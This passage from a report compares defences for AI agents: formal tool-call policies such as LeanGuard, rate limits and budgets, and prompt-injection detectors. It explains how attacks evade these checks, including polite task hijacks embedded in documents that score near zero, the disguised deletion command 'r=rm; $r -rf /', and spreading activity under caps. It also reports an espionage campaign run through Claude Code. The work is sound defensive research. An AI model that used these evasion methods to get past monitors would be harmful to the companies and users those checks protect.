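The last two payments would probably pass a detector as well, since neither needs any instruction to the model. Kim and colleagues treat such cases as a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker supplies false data, such as a payment detail, and the agent does its normal job. *Agenra* (2026), which presents another policy language for agents, also acknowledges that if an attacker has corrupted a directory, a monitor can apply its rule correctly and still approve the wrong address. Under the payment rule, the person who approves an invoice must judge whether it is honest. The rule also checks payments one at a time, so twenty approved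 invoices of €5,000 would all go through.

Trident's main example uses a similar rule, with a $5,000 cap and an account number that must come from a vendor record. The amount comes from the email, and with no approved invoice to check it against, only the cap limits it. An attacker who can alter the email could still inflate a genuine bill to $5,000. Requiring an approved invoice would prevent this, but a manager would have to spend time approving invoices.

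### LeanGuard's results

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of strict rules on agents. LeanGuard checks every proposed tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language also used to write mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. A call runs only if some rule permits it, it meets every requirement and no rule forbids it. If the check cannot find a fact it needs, it refuses the call. Rules can depend on earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it. LeanGuard also records each approved call before the tool runs, so an agent that sent a payment and got no response from the bank could not just send the payment again.

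The researchers proved that the program making these decisions always follows the formal meaning of the rules, but the proof does not show that the rules themselves are right. The proof comes close to meeting Anderson's third requirement. The policies for 43 customer-service tools take up 583 lines, which a person can read in an afternoon.

The first test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. It contains no attackers, so it measures ordinary mistakes. Five small and medium-sized Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks, and LeanGuard sorted the calls it stopped into five categories.

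| Category | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | Calling a tool that only the customer can use | 551 |
| State incompatibility | Cancelling a flight that has already departed | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | Cancelling a flight before looking up its details | 411 |
| Authorisation failure | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 |
| Policy prohibition | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |

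LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, counting some in more than one category, and 72 of these were technical faults. Most of the stopped calls would probably have done no harm. Without the guard, 33 forbidden calls changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. This is a minimum, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether the customer had agreed. With the guard there were none, which follows from the design, since LeanGuard's own rules define which calls are forbidden.

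The attacks came from seven domains of DTap, a benchmark of direct and indirect prompt injections. The table gives the results on both benchmarks, with LeanGuard explaining each refusal to the agent.

| Measure | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeed, DTap | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed, DTap | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Honest tasks completed, DTap | 53.1% | 12.5% |
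| Direct attacks that succeed, DTap telecoms only | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Honest tasks completed, DTap telecoms only | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Honest tasks completed, τ²-bench | 72.7% | 70.9% |

Completion of honest tasks collapsed on DTap because the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. They could not book a trip, place a trade or register a patient. Telecoms tasks rarely needed changes, and there the guard did not reduce completion. The restriction also makes the guard look better against attacks, because any attack that needs to change a record fails automatically. On τ²-bench the agents could make changes, but nobody attacked them. Neither test measures how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that has to issue payments while someone is trying to misdirect them.

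When refusals came with an explanation, the score on τ²-bench fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. The score fell further, to 68.9%, when the agent learned only that its call had not run. Agents given an explanation more often met the missing requirement and retried successfully, but they did so for only 9.1% of refused actions. Scores fell most on retail tasks, by 7.9 points even with explanations.

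LeanGuard let through no call that changed anything in any of the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent said to the customer, such as a false bill amount or a request for passport details under a pretext, and a policy on tool calls has no effect on that.

LeanGuard blocked every call whose effects it could not determine. These made up 13% of the calls it blocked (3,187 of 24,461) in attack runs across six of the seven domains. Across all the guarded DTap runs, almost half of such calls were general shell commands. Others were stock trades at the market price, which have no fixed cost to compare with a limit. Blocking all these calls is safe but rules out any task that depends on them.

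### Who writes the rules

A policy only stops what its writers thought of. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a missing rule, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, even with error-checking tools. Writing policies can also take considerable work. For DTap, Sankar and colleagues needed a reviewed description of each of 199 tools.

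Most advocates now let a model write the first draft of a policy. LeanGuard uses drafts written this way and corrected by hand. Wang and colleagues tested rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Such a draft saves time, but someone still has to find the hazards it misses.

What the model reads while writing the policy matters more. Progent's model reads tool results, so an attacker can use them to try to make it widen the policy. On Trident's benchmark, where injections sit inside the content that the task depends on, 7.0–41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded when the researchers approved every update. This is far above the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo. It also brings back the original problem, because an attacker who can manipulate the model that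 writes the rules can change the rules. Trident's policy-writing model receives only the user's request, the tool descriptions and the company's permanent rules.

Those permanent rules may need less work than expected. The researchers replaced their handwritten rules with a generic policy that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. The share of attacks that succeeded when every approval request was granted rose only from 4.1% to 5.8%, and the agent completed almost as many tasks.

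### What strict rules cost

The strictest designs can make an agent nearly useless for some work. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, but in Trident's tests it completed 42% with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Trident's own benchmark, where 43 of the 45 tasks leave part of the plan to the content the agent reads, CaMeL completed 7% and 9%, and FIDES completed 4% and 3%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded there, but in 574 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1 it refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

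Allowing exceptions recovers much of this. When users could approve calls that broke the policy, FIDES completed 75% of attacked runs with Sonnet 4.5, though 6% of attacks succeeded if users approved everything. Trident completed 54–74% of attacked runs, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, Trident completed about 61% of tasks, compared with about 86% for an unprotected agent, and each run cost several times as much. Of 48 failed runs reviewed, only one failed because the agent needed text that Trident hides. Nearly all the others failed because the models made mistakes, such as picking the wrong record, so stronger models might reduce the loss.

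*Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only allow or block an action must either refuse some honest work or let some attacks through, because it often can't tell whether the action is legitimate when the agent proposes it. Kairos can hold back an action's effects and release them after a later check. A finance department could do something similar by queuing the agent's payments for a clerk to review together at the end of the day. Such a delay wouldn't work for an agent that needs the result before it can continue.

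### Tools that can do anything

The payment rule works because a payment has an amount and an account. A shell command is a line of text that can do almost anything, and the same action can be written in endless ways. Yang gives the example `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which stores the name of the delete command in a variable and then uses the variable to delete every file. A rule that looks for the usual form, `rm -rf /`, misses it.

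Yang's system uses nine techniques to rewrite commands into a plainer form before it applies its rules. It gave the right verdict on about 93% of disguised commands, but Yang had already patched the rules, so it may do worse on new disguises. It also offers much weaker assurance than the payment rule, since an attacker can keep trying new forms until one passes.

*Tether* (2026) watches the requests that a running program makes to the operating system and largely ignores the text of the command that started it. It translates these requests into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". A rule can then forbid uploading a file of bank details, whatever command started the upload. The rules depend on this translation, so if the monitor mistakes an upload for something harmless, it will let the upload through.

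Removing the shell is often the better answer. The accounts-payable agent runs scripts only to produce a weekly spreadsheet, so the finance department could replace the shell with a tool that can only write spreadsheets. A coding agent has no such substitute, because running arbitrary programs is a large part of its job.

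## The case for rate limits, quotas and budgets

Unlike an access policy, a limit doesn't require its writers to anticipate each kind of harm or understand how an attack works. If the accounts-payable agent can pay out at most €50,000 a week, the company knows that is the most it can lose through that agent each week, whether the cause is a forged email, a fault in the harness or an attack that nobody has invented yet.

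Limits also cover sequences of individually harmless steps, such as the twenty approved invoices that the payment rule would let through. Madhu Parthasarathy, who leads the agent platform at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives similar examples in AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. One agent places several orders, each below the approval threshold, and nothing tracks the total. Another retries a failing tool all night and uses up its tokens.

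The mechanism is also easy to check. The software adds to a counter and compares the total with a limit, which is simple enough for a person to analyse completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use an algorithm called the token bucket, including those that Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes for access to the company's models. The "tokens" in the bucket are permits to make a call and have nothing to do with the tokens that models process. Applied to payments, it works like this:

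1. The bucket starts full, with *b* permits.
2. New permits arrive at a steady rate of *r* a minute. The software discards any that don't fit.
3. Each payment uses up one permit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses the payment or holds it until the next permit arrives.

At the start of any *t*-minute period, the bucket holds at most *b* permits, and at most *rt* more arrive during it. The agent can therefore make at most *b* + *rt* payments in that period, however it spaces them.

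Suppose the finance department sets *b* = 10 and *r* = 2. The agent can then make at most 12 payments in any one minute, but it can make 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 in an hour and 2,890 in a day. At €5,000 each, that is €650,000 in an hour and about €14.5 million in a day.

With a slower bucket, where *b* = 4 and one new permit arrives every ten minutes, the agent can pay out at most €50,000 in an hour. But a legitimate Friday run of 30 invoices would take more than four hours, and the agent could still send about €5 million over a full week. The department therefore needs a cap on total value, whatever rate it chooses. A budget of €50,000 a week stops the agent after ten payments of €5,000, whether it makes them in one minute or over five days, and doesn't delay a long run of small invoices.

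The rate limit is still useful because it restricts how much the agent can pay out before someone stops it. If an alarm goes off at the first bad payment and a clerk can switch the agent off within 15 minutes, the original settings allow at most 40 payments in that time, worth €200,000. Halving the clerk's response time lowers that maximum by €75,000.

### Windows, steps, totals and breakers

A simple rate limit counts calls in a fixed window and resets the counter on the hour. An agent limited to 60 calls an hour could make 60 at 10:59 and another 60 at 11:00. A sliding window prevents this by counting the calls in the 60 minutes before each new one, though the software has to store the time of each recent call. Either version lets the agent make all 60 calls in one second. A provider can prevent that by enforcing the limit over shorter intervals. Anthropic, for example, notes that it may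 enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

A concurrency cap limits how many calls or connections are open at once. It catches use that barely shows up in other counts, such as a research session that holds a connection open for hours with little traffic.

A step cap limits how many times the harness can repeat its loop in one run. AWS's managed harness defaults to 75 steps and one hour per run, with no cap on tokens unless the developer adds one. These defaults would stop a runaway loop, but they could also stop legitimate work. If the accounts-payable agent makes one ledger query and one payment for each invoice, with one call per step, 40 invoices take 80 steps, which is over the default limit.

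A circuit breaker stops the agent once a threshold is crossed and keeps it stopped until a person or a timer resets it. This suits faults that a rate limit would only slow down, since a rate-limited agent stuck in a loop could keep making two useless calls a minute for weeks. The three-refusal rule in Anthropic's coding agent is a circuit breaker.

The finance department could use all of these together with a quota and a budget, and each limit leaves something open.

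| Limit | Setting for the accounts-payable agent | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | 10 payments at once, then 2 a minute | €650,000 in an hour |
| Concurrency cap | 1 payment in progress at a time | Any number of payments in sequence |
| Step cap | 200 steps per task | Another 200 steps in the next task |
| Quota | 40 payments a week | 40 payments of €5,000, or €200,000 |
| Budget | €50,000 a week | A fraudulent payment of €4,900 |
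| Circuit breaker | Halt after 3 refused payments in a row | Fraudulent payments that nothing refuses |

### Caps per call, per session and per turn

Noumi and colleagues' security-testing agent once ran for six hours on a scan that normally finished within an hour, because one tool kept investigating a single parameter and nothing stopped it. The team now applies three separate caps.

The tool that looks for one common flaw in databases may run for up to 30 minutes per call. Ten such calls would add up to five hours, so a second cap allows 60 minutes per session. The software sets each call's deadline to the call cap or the time left in the session, whichever is shorter, so a call that begins after 45 minutes have been used gets 15 minutes.

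The two time caps don't limit the model that directs the scan, which can use tokens turn after turn without running any tool, so the team also caps it at 50 turns. The time caps are still needed because one turn can start a tool that runs for hours.

Noumi and colleagues also derive a formula for the time cap on a call. They assume running times follow a Pareto distribution, in which most runs are short and a few are extremely long. A run that has already lasted β minutes then has a chance of roughly α/β of finishing in the next minute, where α is a constant that is smaller when very long runs are more common. If a finished run is worth *v* and each minute costs *c*, waiting another minute is worthwhile only while *v*α/β is greater than *c*, so the best cap is β = α*v*/*c*. With α = 0.5 and a finished run worth 60 minutes of running costs, the cap is 30 minutes. The formula depends on a model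 of running times, not on measurements, and most teams would have to guess *v*. They should probably guess high, because a cap that is too high loses much less than one that is too low.

They also reserve 5–10% of the session's budget for writing the report. Otherwise, a scan that runs out of time before finding anything could look like a clean result.

The same problem occurs across sessions. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap on one agent session, which developers can also attach to a deployment, a configuration that starts sessions repeatedly. The cap applies to each run separately. With a $20 cap and a run every hour, the agent could spend $14,400 in a 30-day month without exceeding the cap on any run. To cap monthly spending, the developer needs another limit on the workspace or the whole organisation.

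Agents that start other agents raise a similar problem, because ten helpers with a budget of $20 each can spend $200. Anthropic has all the agents in a session share one budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a more general design, in which software charges each action to the process that took it and to every process above it in the chain, so an agent can't gain budget by delegating. An action that passes the budget check must still satisfy the system's access rules.

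### Where limits sit and what they count

Model providers count requests, tokens and money. Anthropic applies its limits to a whole organisation and lets customers set lower ones for each workspace, a division that can have its own keys. A provider can't usually tell which of a company's agents or tasks sent a request, but the company can set a separate cap for its accounts-payable agent by giving it its own workspace. Unlike the company's gateway or harness, the provider also counts requests from a thief who copies the company's key and calls the model directly.

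Token limits don't always count every token. Anthropic's standard input limits exclude tokens read from a cache, a store of recently processed text. If the limit is 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of the input comes from the cache, a customer can process 10 million tokens a minute. An agent resends most of its input at every step, so a looping agent can use far more than the nominal limit. Anthropic still bills for the cached tokens, at a reduced rate.

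AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes limits on requests, tokens and connections for each caller, target or tool. An administrator can block a caller by setting its rate to zero, which takes effect within 30 seconds. AWS warns customers not to rely on these limits alone as a security boundary. If the rate-limit service is down, or the gateway can't identify the caller, the request goes through. LeanGuard instead refuses any call when it lacks a fact it needs to check that call.

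AWS's gateway limits cover seconds and minutes, so they can't hold an agent to a weekly total. A running total requires a record of earlier calls, but Cedar gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026). In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on earlier actions to Cedar's rules. A Dogwood policy can add up what an agent has spent in a session and refuse any further purchase, however small, once the total reaches the budget. According to AWS, such policies work only if the gateway and all its targets are in the same account and region. The total also covers only one session, so a weekly cap on payments would need a counter that persists across sessions, perhaps at the bank.

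The harness is closest to the task and can count its steps, tool calls and running time. It usually has no information about the company's other agents, and a fault in the harness may also disable the limit.

A limit caps only the quantity it counts, wherever it is enforced. Anthropic's session budget covers model tokens, web searches and running time. An agent with a $1.25 session budget could still send €50,000 to suppliers, because payments made through a tool don't count towards it.

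### Alerts and hard stops

Some spending limits only send alerts. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes an alert that sends a notification at a chosen amount and lets requests continue. OpenAI's "monthly spend limit" makes requests fail only if someone also switches on "Enforce a hard limit". Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* similarly describes both budgets that only send alerts and caps that pause a service. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a cap that rejects requests.

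| Setting | What it covers | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spend alert | Organisation or project, monthly | Sends a notification; requests continue |
| OpenAI, enforced spend limit | Organisation or project, monthly | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud, alerts-only budget | The scope the customer chooses | Sends alerts; usage continues |
| Google Cloud, spend cap | One service in one project, monthly | New requests stop; those in progress finish |
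| Anthropic, spend limit | Organisation or workspace, monthly | Requests fail |
| Anthropic, session budget | One agent session | The session pauses after the requests in progress |
| Mistral AI, spending limit | Workspace, monthly | Requests fail |

Some of the hard stops have gaps. If an administrator lifts a Google Cloud cap to get a service running again, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the administrator also raises the amount. Anthropic warns that a limit on an organisation's default workspace may not count or stop its managed agents' sessions, though the organisation-wide limit does both. Enforcement can also lag behind spending. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes for one type of cap, and the customer pays for the excess. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their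 budgets.

Companies also need to recheck these settings from time to time. OpenAI's project budgets were once only soft thresholds, according to a thread on its developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, reports that OpenAI removed hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them in July. He also notes that each provider's cap covers only what that provider bills. A company whose agents use both Claude and Gemini has to add up the total itself.

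A hard stop can also do damage. If one looping agent uses up the organisation's monthly limit on the twentieth, all the other agents stop too, and suppliers may go unpaid until somebody raises the limit. An attacker could cause this on purpose. Smaller caps within the overall limit reduce the risk. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which always leaves at least 10,000 for the others. An alert at half the monthly limit also helps, because it gives someone time to find the loop before all the agents stop.

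### What volume and tempo reveal

The counts used to enforce a limit can also help operators detect problems. If an accounts-payable agent normally makes a few hundred ledger queries a night and suddenly makes forty thousand, it is probably stuck in a loop, and an operator can notice this without reading any of the queries. Different problems affect different counts. A retry loop raises the number of requests, while a task that needs unusually long reasoning raises the number of tokens.

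In its cost guidance, AWS describes alarms that go off when a measure rises two or three standard deviations above normal. These alarms have the same trouble with rare events as detectors that read text. If a count followed a bell curve and the software checked it every minute, it would exceed the lower threshold by chance about 33 times a day and the higher one about twice. Agents work in bursts, so false alarms could be much more frequent.

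A sudden rise in usage can be a sign of a stolen key. Anthropic limits how fast an organisation's use of a model can rise above its recent peak, and refuses requests beyond that even when they are within the ordinary rate limit. This would slow a thief who started using a little-used key heavily, but not one who kept to the owner's usual volume. A limit high enough for a whole company can also allow a thief heavy use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

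The speed of requests helped expose a much larger operation. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, using Claude Code to break into about thirty organisations. The group's software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, and its operators told Claude they were testing defences, but the volume and speed of the requests were harder to disguise. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports thousands of requests at the peak, at a sustained rate of several a second. The company concluded from the volume and pattern of activity that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work. Far more data also went into the model than text came out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person.

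The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, though a handful of the intrusions succeeded. This is good evidence that volume and speed can expose an attack whose individual steps look innocent. Such detection may be harder now that many legitimate agents work at the same speed. Anthropic's standard limits for most of its models start at 1,000 requests a minute (about 17 a second) or more. High speed shows that a machine is at work, but investigators need other evidence, such as the customer's usual behaviour or the content of the requests, to tell an intruder from a busy software team.

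### Harm that stays under every limit

An agent can do harm with a single call that costs little to run. It can pay €4,900 to a fraudster, delete a database or email a customer list to a stranger, and a call counter will go up by only one each time. Counting something closer to the harm helps in some cases. *Agent libOS* has budgets for the bytes an agent reads and writes, which could stop it from copying a large database but probably not from leaking a password, since that is only a few bytes long.

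Patient attackers can also stay within a budget. Suppose the company normally pays its suppliers €35,000 a week and sets the cap at €50,000 to allow for busy periods. Someone who can create false invoices could take €15,000 in an ordinary week, or up to €780,000 a year, without exceeding the cap. Lowering the cap to €40,000 would reduce the possible theft to €260,000 a year but would block genuine payments in weeks when suppliers billed more than that.

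Attackers can also spread their activity over many accounts. The clearest examples come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

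Anthropic later attributed an even larger campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged at most about 860 a day, or one every 100 seconds. A limit of one request a minute, a thousandth of Anthropic's lowest standard limit for the models involved, would still have allowed that average. The campaign's size was visible only across accounts, and the operators made the accounts hard to link by using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

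## Do detectors recognise kinds of attack they were not built for?

A detector learns from examples of past attacks, so it is less general than a budget, which caps spending whatever the cause. A detector can often handle new wordings of those attacks, but an attacker can switch to a different kind of attack that it may miss. For example, a detector trained on emails that order the model to disregard its instructions may not flag an invoice with a polite note asking the agent to copy its report to another address.

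In 2026 several researchers tested detectors on unfamiliar attacks. The detectors usually did worse on these, and some caught almost none. Published accuracy figures often don't measure this, because developers tend to test a detector on examples from the same collections they trained it on.

### Three detectors with fixed thresholds

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three small text classifiers that anyone can download. One is from the security company Protect AI. The other two are from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family and have 86 million and 22 million parameters (learned weights).

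Biswas set each detector's threshold on 399 harmless prompts so that it flagged about 1% of them. The thresholds then stayed fixed while the inputs changed, as they would for an operator who tunes a detector before launch and leaves it alone. The attacks fell into four groups:

- Direct attacks were standalone prompts from the same collection as the 399 harmless ones.
- Jailbreaks were also standalone prompts.
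- Harmful insertions put scams or misinformation into an email or a table.
- Task hijacks were instructions in an email or a table that changed the model's task without any harmful wording, such as an order to answer in another language.

The harmful insertions and the hijacks came from BIPIA, a public benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Biswas also tested harmless documents from BIPIA and a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore".

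| Measure | Inputs | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks missed | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmful insertions missed | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Task hijacks missed | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 778 | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless trigger-word prompts flagged | 339 | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

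All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, which are close to what their developers built them to catch. They did badly on task hijacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 145 of 150. At these thresholds the detectors also missed more than half of the direct attacks, so unfamiliar attacks were not the only problem.

ProtectAI flagged 31% of the hijacked documents and 40% of the harmless ones, so flagging 40% of all documents at random would have caught more hijacks.

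One of the five kinds of hijack, an order to translate the answer, is debatable. Biswas removed BIPIA's milder instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, because a detector could reasonably pass them, and an order to translate is not very different. Leaving it out hardly changes the result. ProtectAI's detector misses 64% of the remaining hijacks and the larger Prompt Guard misses 66%. A more serious limitation is that all the documents came from one benchmark, with the instruction always at the end.

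### Misses that look safe

A missed attack is more dangerous when its score is close to zero. Suppose the finance department blocks emails that score above 0.5 and sends those between 0.1 and 0.5 to a clerk. The clerk would still check an attack that scores 0.4, but one that scores 0.001 would go straight to the agent along with the genuine invoices. Sending doubtful inputs to a slower detector has the same weakness, because an email that scores 0.001 wouldn't be treated as doubtful.

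Biswas measures the problem with a quantity called severity. If a detector misses *m* attacks and gives them scores *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

S = (1/*m*) × Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Three missed attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006 have a severity of 0.997. In the tests, severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every attack group with at least ten misses, while miss rates varied from 1% to 97%. The smaller Prompt Guard missed far more attacks than the larger one, but the two models' scores on the attacks they missed were about equally close to zero.

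The thresholds explain part of this result. A missed attack must score below the threshold *t*, so its severity can't fall below 1 − *t*. The larger Prompt Guard had a threshold of 0.004, which guarantees a severity of at least 0.996. Biswas therefore also checked the scores and found that the average missed attack scored between about 0.001 and 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the detector's threshold.

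The scores of all 150 hijacks, caught or missed, are better evidence. The larger Prompt Guard gave them an average score of about 0.003, so at a threshold of 0.5, a common default, it could have caught at most one.

A smaller test of the same detector, in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The detector flagged all three explicit jailbreaks but none of the 19 bundles of files containing attacks on agents, and it gave the "harmless" label a score of at least 0.991 for every bundle. However, the researchers cut each bundle to 512 tokens, so the detector may not have received all of the attack text.

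Expected calibration error, a standard check on a detector's scores, can hide such misses. With a well-calibrated detector, for example, 20% of the emails that score 0.2 are attacks. To measure calibration, engineers group inputs with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its actual share of attacks. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

For the larger Prompt Guard on harmful insertions, this error was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 test documents were attacks, so the harmless documents dominated the average. A broken detector that scored every document at zero would have had an error of 60/838, or 0.072. In the accounts-payable mailbox, where two of every 1,000 emails are attacks, its error would be 0.002. Biswas proves that, in general, *m* missed attacks with scores near zero add at most *m*/*N*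 to the error over *N* inputs, so a detector that misses every attack looks better as attacks become rarer.

The detector caught 78% of the attacks because its threshold was so low that a score of 0.01 was enough to trigger a block, so the 0.907 is not the share it missed. But an operator who read a score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of attack would be badly wrong.

### What the detectors respond to

A detector that recognised indirect injection would score an instruction higher inside a supplier's email, where only data belongs, than on its own. Biswas tested this with two sets of instructions, one with harmful wording and one without, and presented each set alone and inside the same documents. The table shows the average scores.

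| Instruction | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless wording, alone | 0.523 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Harmless wording, in a document | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Harmful wording, alone | 0.226 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Harmful wording, in a document | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.012 |

The larger Prompt Guard responded mainly to harmful wording. Moving a harmlessly worded instruction into a document, which turns it into an injection, raised its score only from 0.001 to 0.005.

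Biswas draws the same conclusion about all three detectors, but it fits ProtectAI's less well, which scored harmless wording higher than harmful wording when the instruction stood alone. Its main weakness was that placing the instruction in an ordinary document lowered the score about sevenfold. Length doesn't explain the drop, because a harmlessly worded instruction scored 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding around it and 0.007 in the same length of coherent text.

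These detectors may well miss a fraudulent note giving the accounts-payable agent new bank details. The note contains no threats, talk of weapons or mention of the model's rules, and it sits in an ordinary business email, where these detectors gave their lowest scores.

A detector could still be useful if it missed only attacks that would have failed anyway, so Biswas tested the harmful insertions and the hijacks on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, by asking each to summarise the document containing the attack. About 41% of the attacks worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller. The attacks that ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard missed worked about as often (38–44% of the time) as the ones they caught (37–46%). These two detectors let through 53–68% of the attacks that worked, and the smaller Prompt Guard let through 97–98%.

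Both target models are small and had no other defence, so current commercial agents would probably resist more of these attacks. The models also had no tools to misuse, so the attacks could change only what the models wrote. The comparison between missed and caught attacks is still useful, because it provides no evidence that the detectors are better at catching the dangerous ones.

### False alarms on trigger words

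The same detectors that missed politely worded attacks also flagged harmless prompts that contained suspicious words. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless inputs, they flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of these prompts. They could flag a programmer's question about how to ignore spaces in a file.

Retraining helps less than expected. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors of three designs. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on familiar data (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real), but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics drawn from public collections. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more and false alarms on these prompts at 10% or less. The lowest false-alarm rates that still met the F1 target averaged between 23% and 28%, depending on the design.

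Shire and Kim then added difficult harmless prompts to the training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts of the same type but remained common on prompts from public collections. Since the researchers chose prompts about security, ordinary invoices should cause far fewer alarms. A company whose agents read security bulletins or support tickets about hacked accounts has more reason to worry.

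False alarms can also come from text with no suspicious words. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, collected harmless tool results from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent. PIGuard, a 2025 detector designed to reduce false alarms on trigger words, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message about an updated password. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30% of the harmless results at its default threshold. If the harness stopped each task at the first alarm, that detector would have stopped 69% of attack-free tasks.

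### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

A detector can miss attacks because its scores don't separate them from harmless inputs, in which case no threshold will work, or because the scores separate them reasonably well but the threshold is in the wrong place.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a detector separates attacks from harmless inputs. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

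On the task hijacks, ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. The larger Prompt Guard model scored 0.63 and the smaller one 0.59. Biswas then reset each threshold using the harmless documents, again allowing a 1% false-alarm rate. The miss rates rose to 99%, 96% and 100%, because the original thresholds had caught some hijacks only by also flagging many harmless documents. No threshold would work, so these detectors need different training.

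Biswas also asked a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether each input contained a prompt injection, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. This judge's AUROC on hijacks was 0.909, far better than the classifiers', but it missed 80.5% of the hijacks at the threshold set on direct prompts. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so the threshold was stricter on documents than the intended 1%. The judge flagged only 2.9% of the trigger-word prompts.

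Biswas concludes that only the judge's threshold was wrong. That may be too generous, because AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including ones no operator would accept. Only the three classifiers had their thresholds retuned, so it is unclear how many hijacks the judge would catch at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show how misleading a high AUROC can be. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal state, including a linear probe, on twelve jailbreak families and four language models. On Llama-2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family but caught only 11% of its attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. The missed attacks had nearly identical scores just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly caught them all and raised the false-positive rate to 7.6%. Another 22 false alarms per 1,000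 harmless inputs might be worth it, but an operator would need examples of the family to know where to put the threshold.

On Llama-3, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for that family but caught 0.2% of its attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. When the target was 1% false alarms, no detector that used internal state caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the twelve families. The attackers used published jailbreaks and did not try to avoid the detectors.

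Tehabsim and colleagues also tested thresholds set on harmless text that differs from real traffic. When they set the linear probe's threshold on curated instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms, it flagged 12–20% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms close to the target, but the probe then caught fewer attacks. Its average detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Detectors tuned on curated text can therefore look much better in tests than they would in a customer's hands.

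### Do newer or retrained detectors do better?

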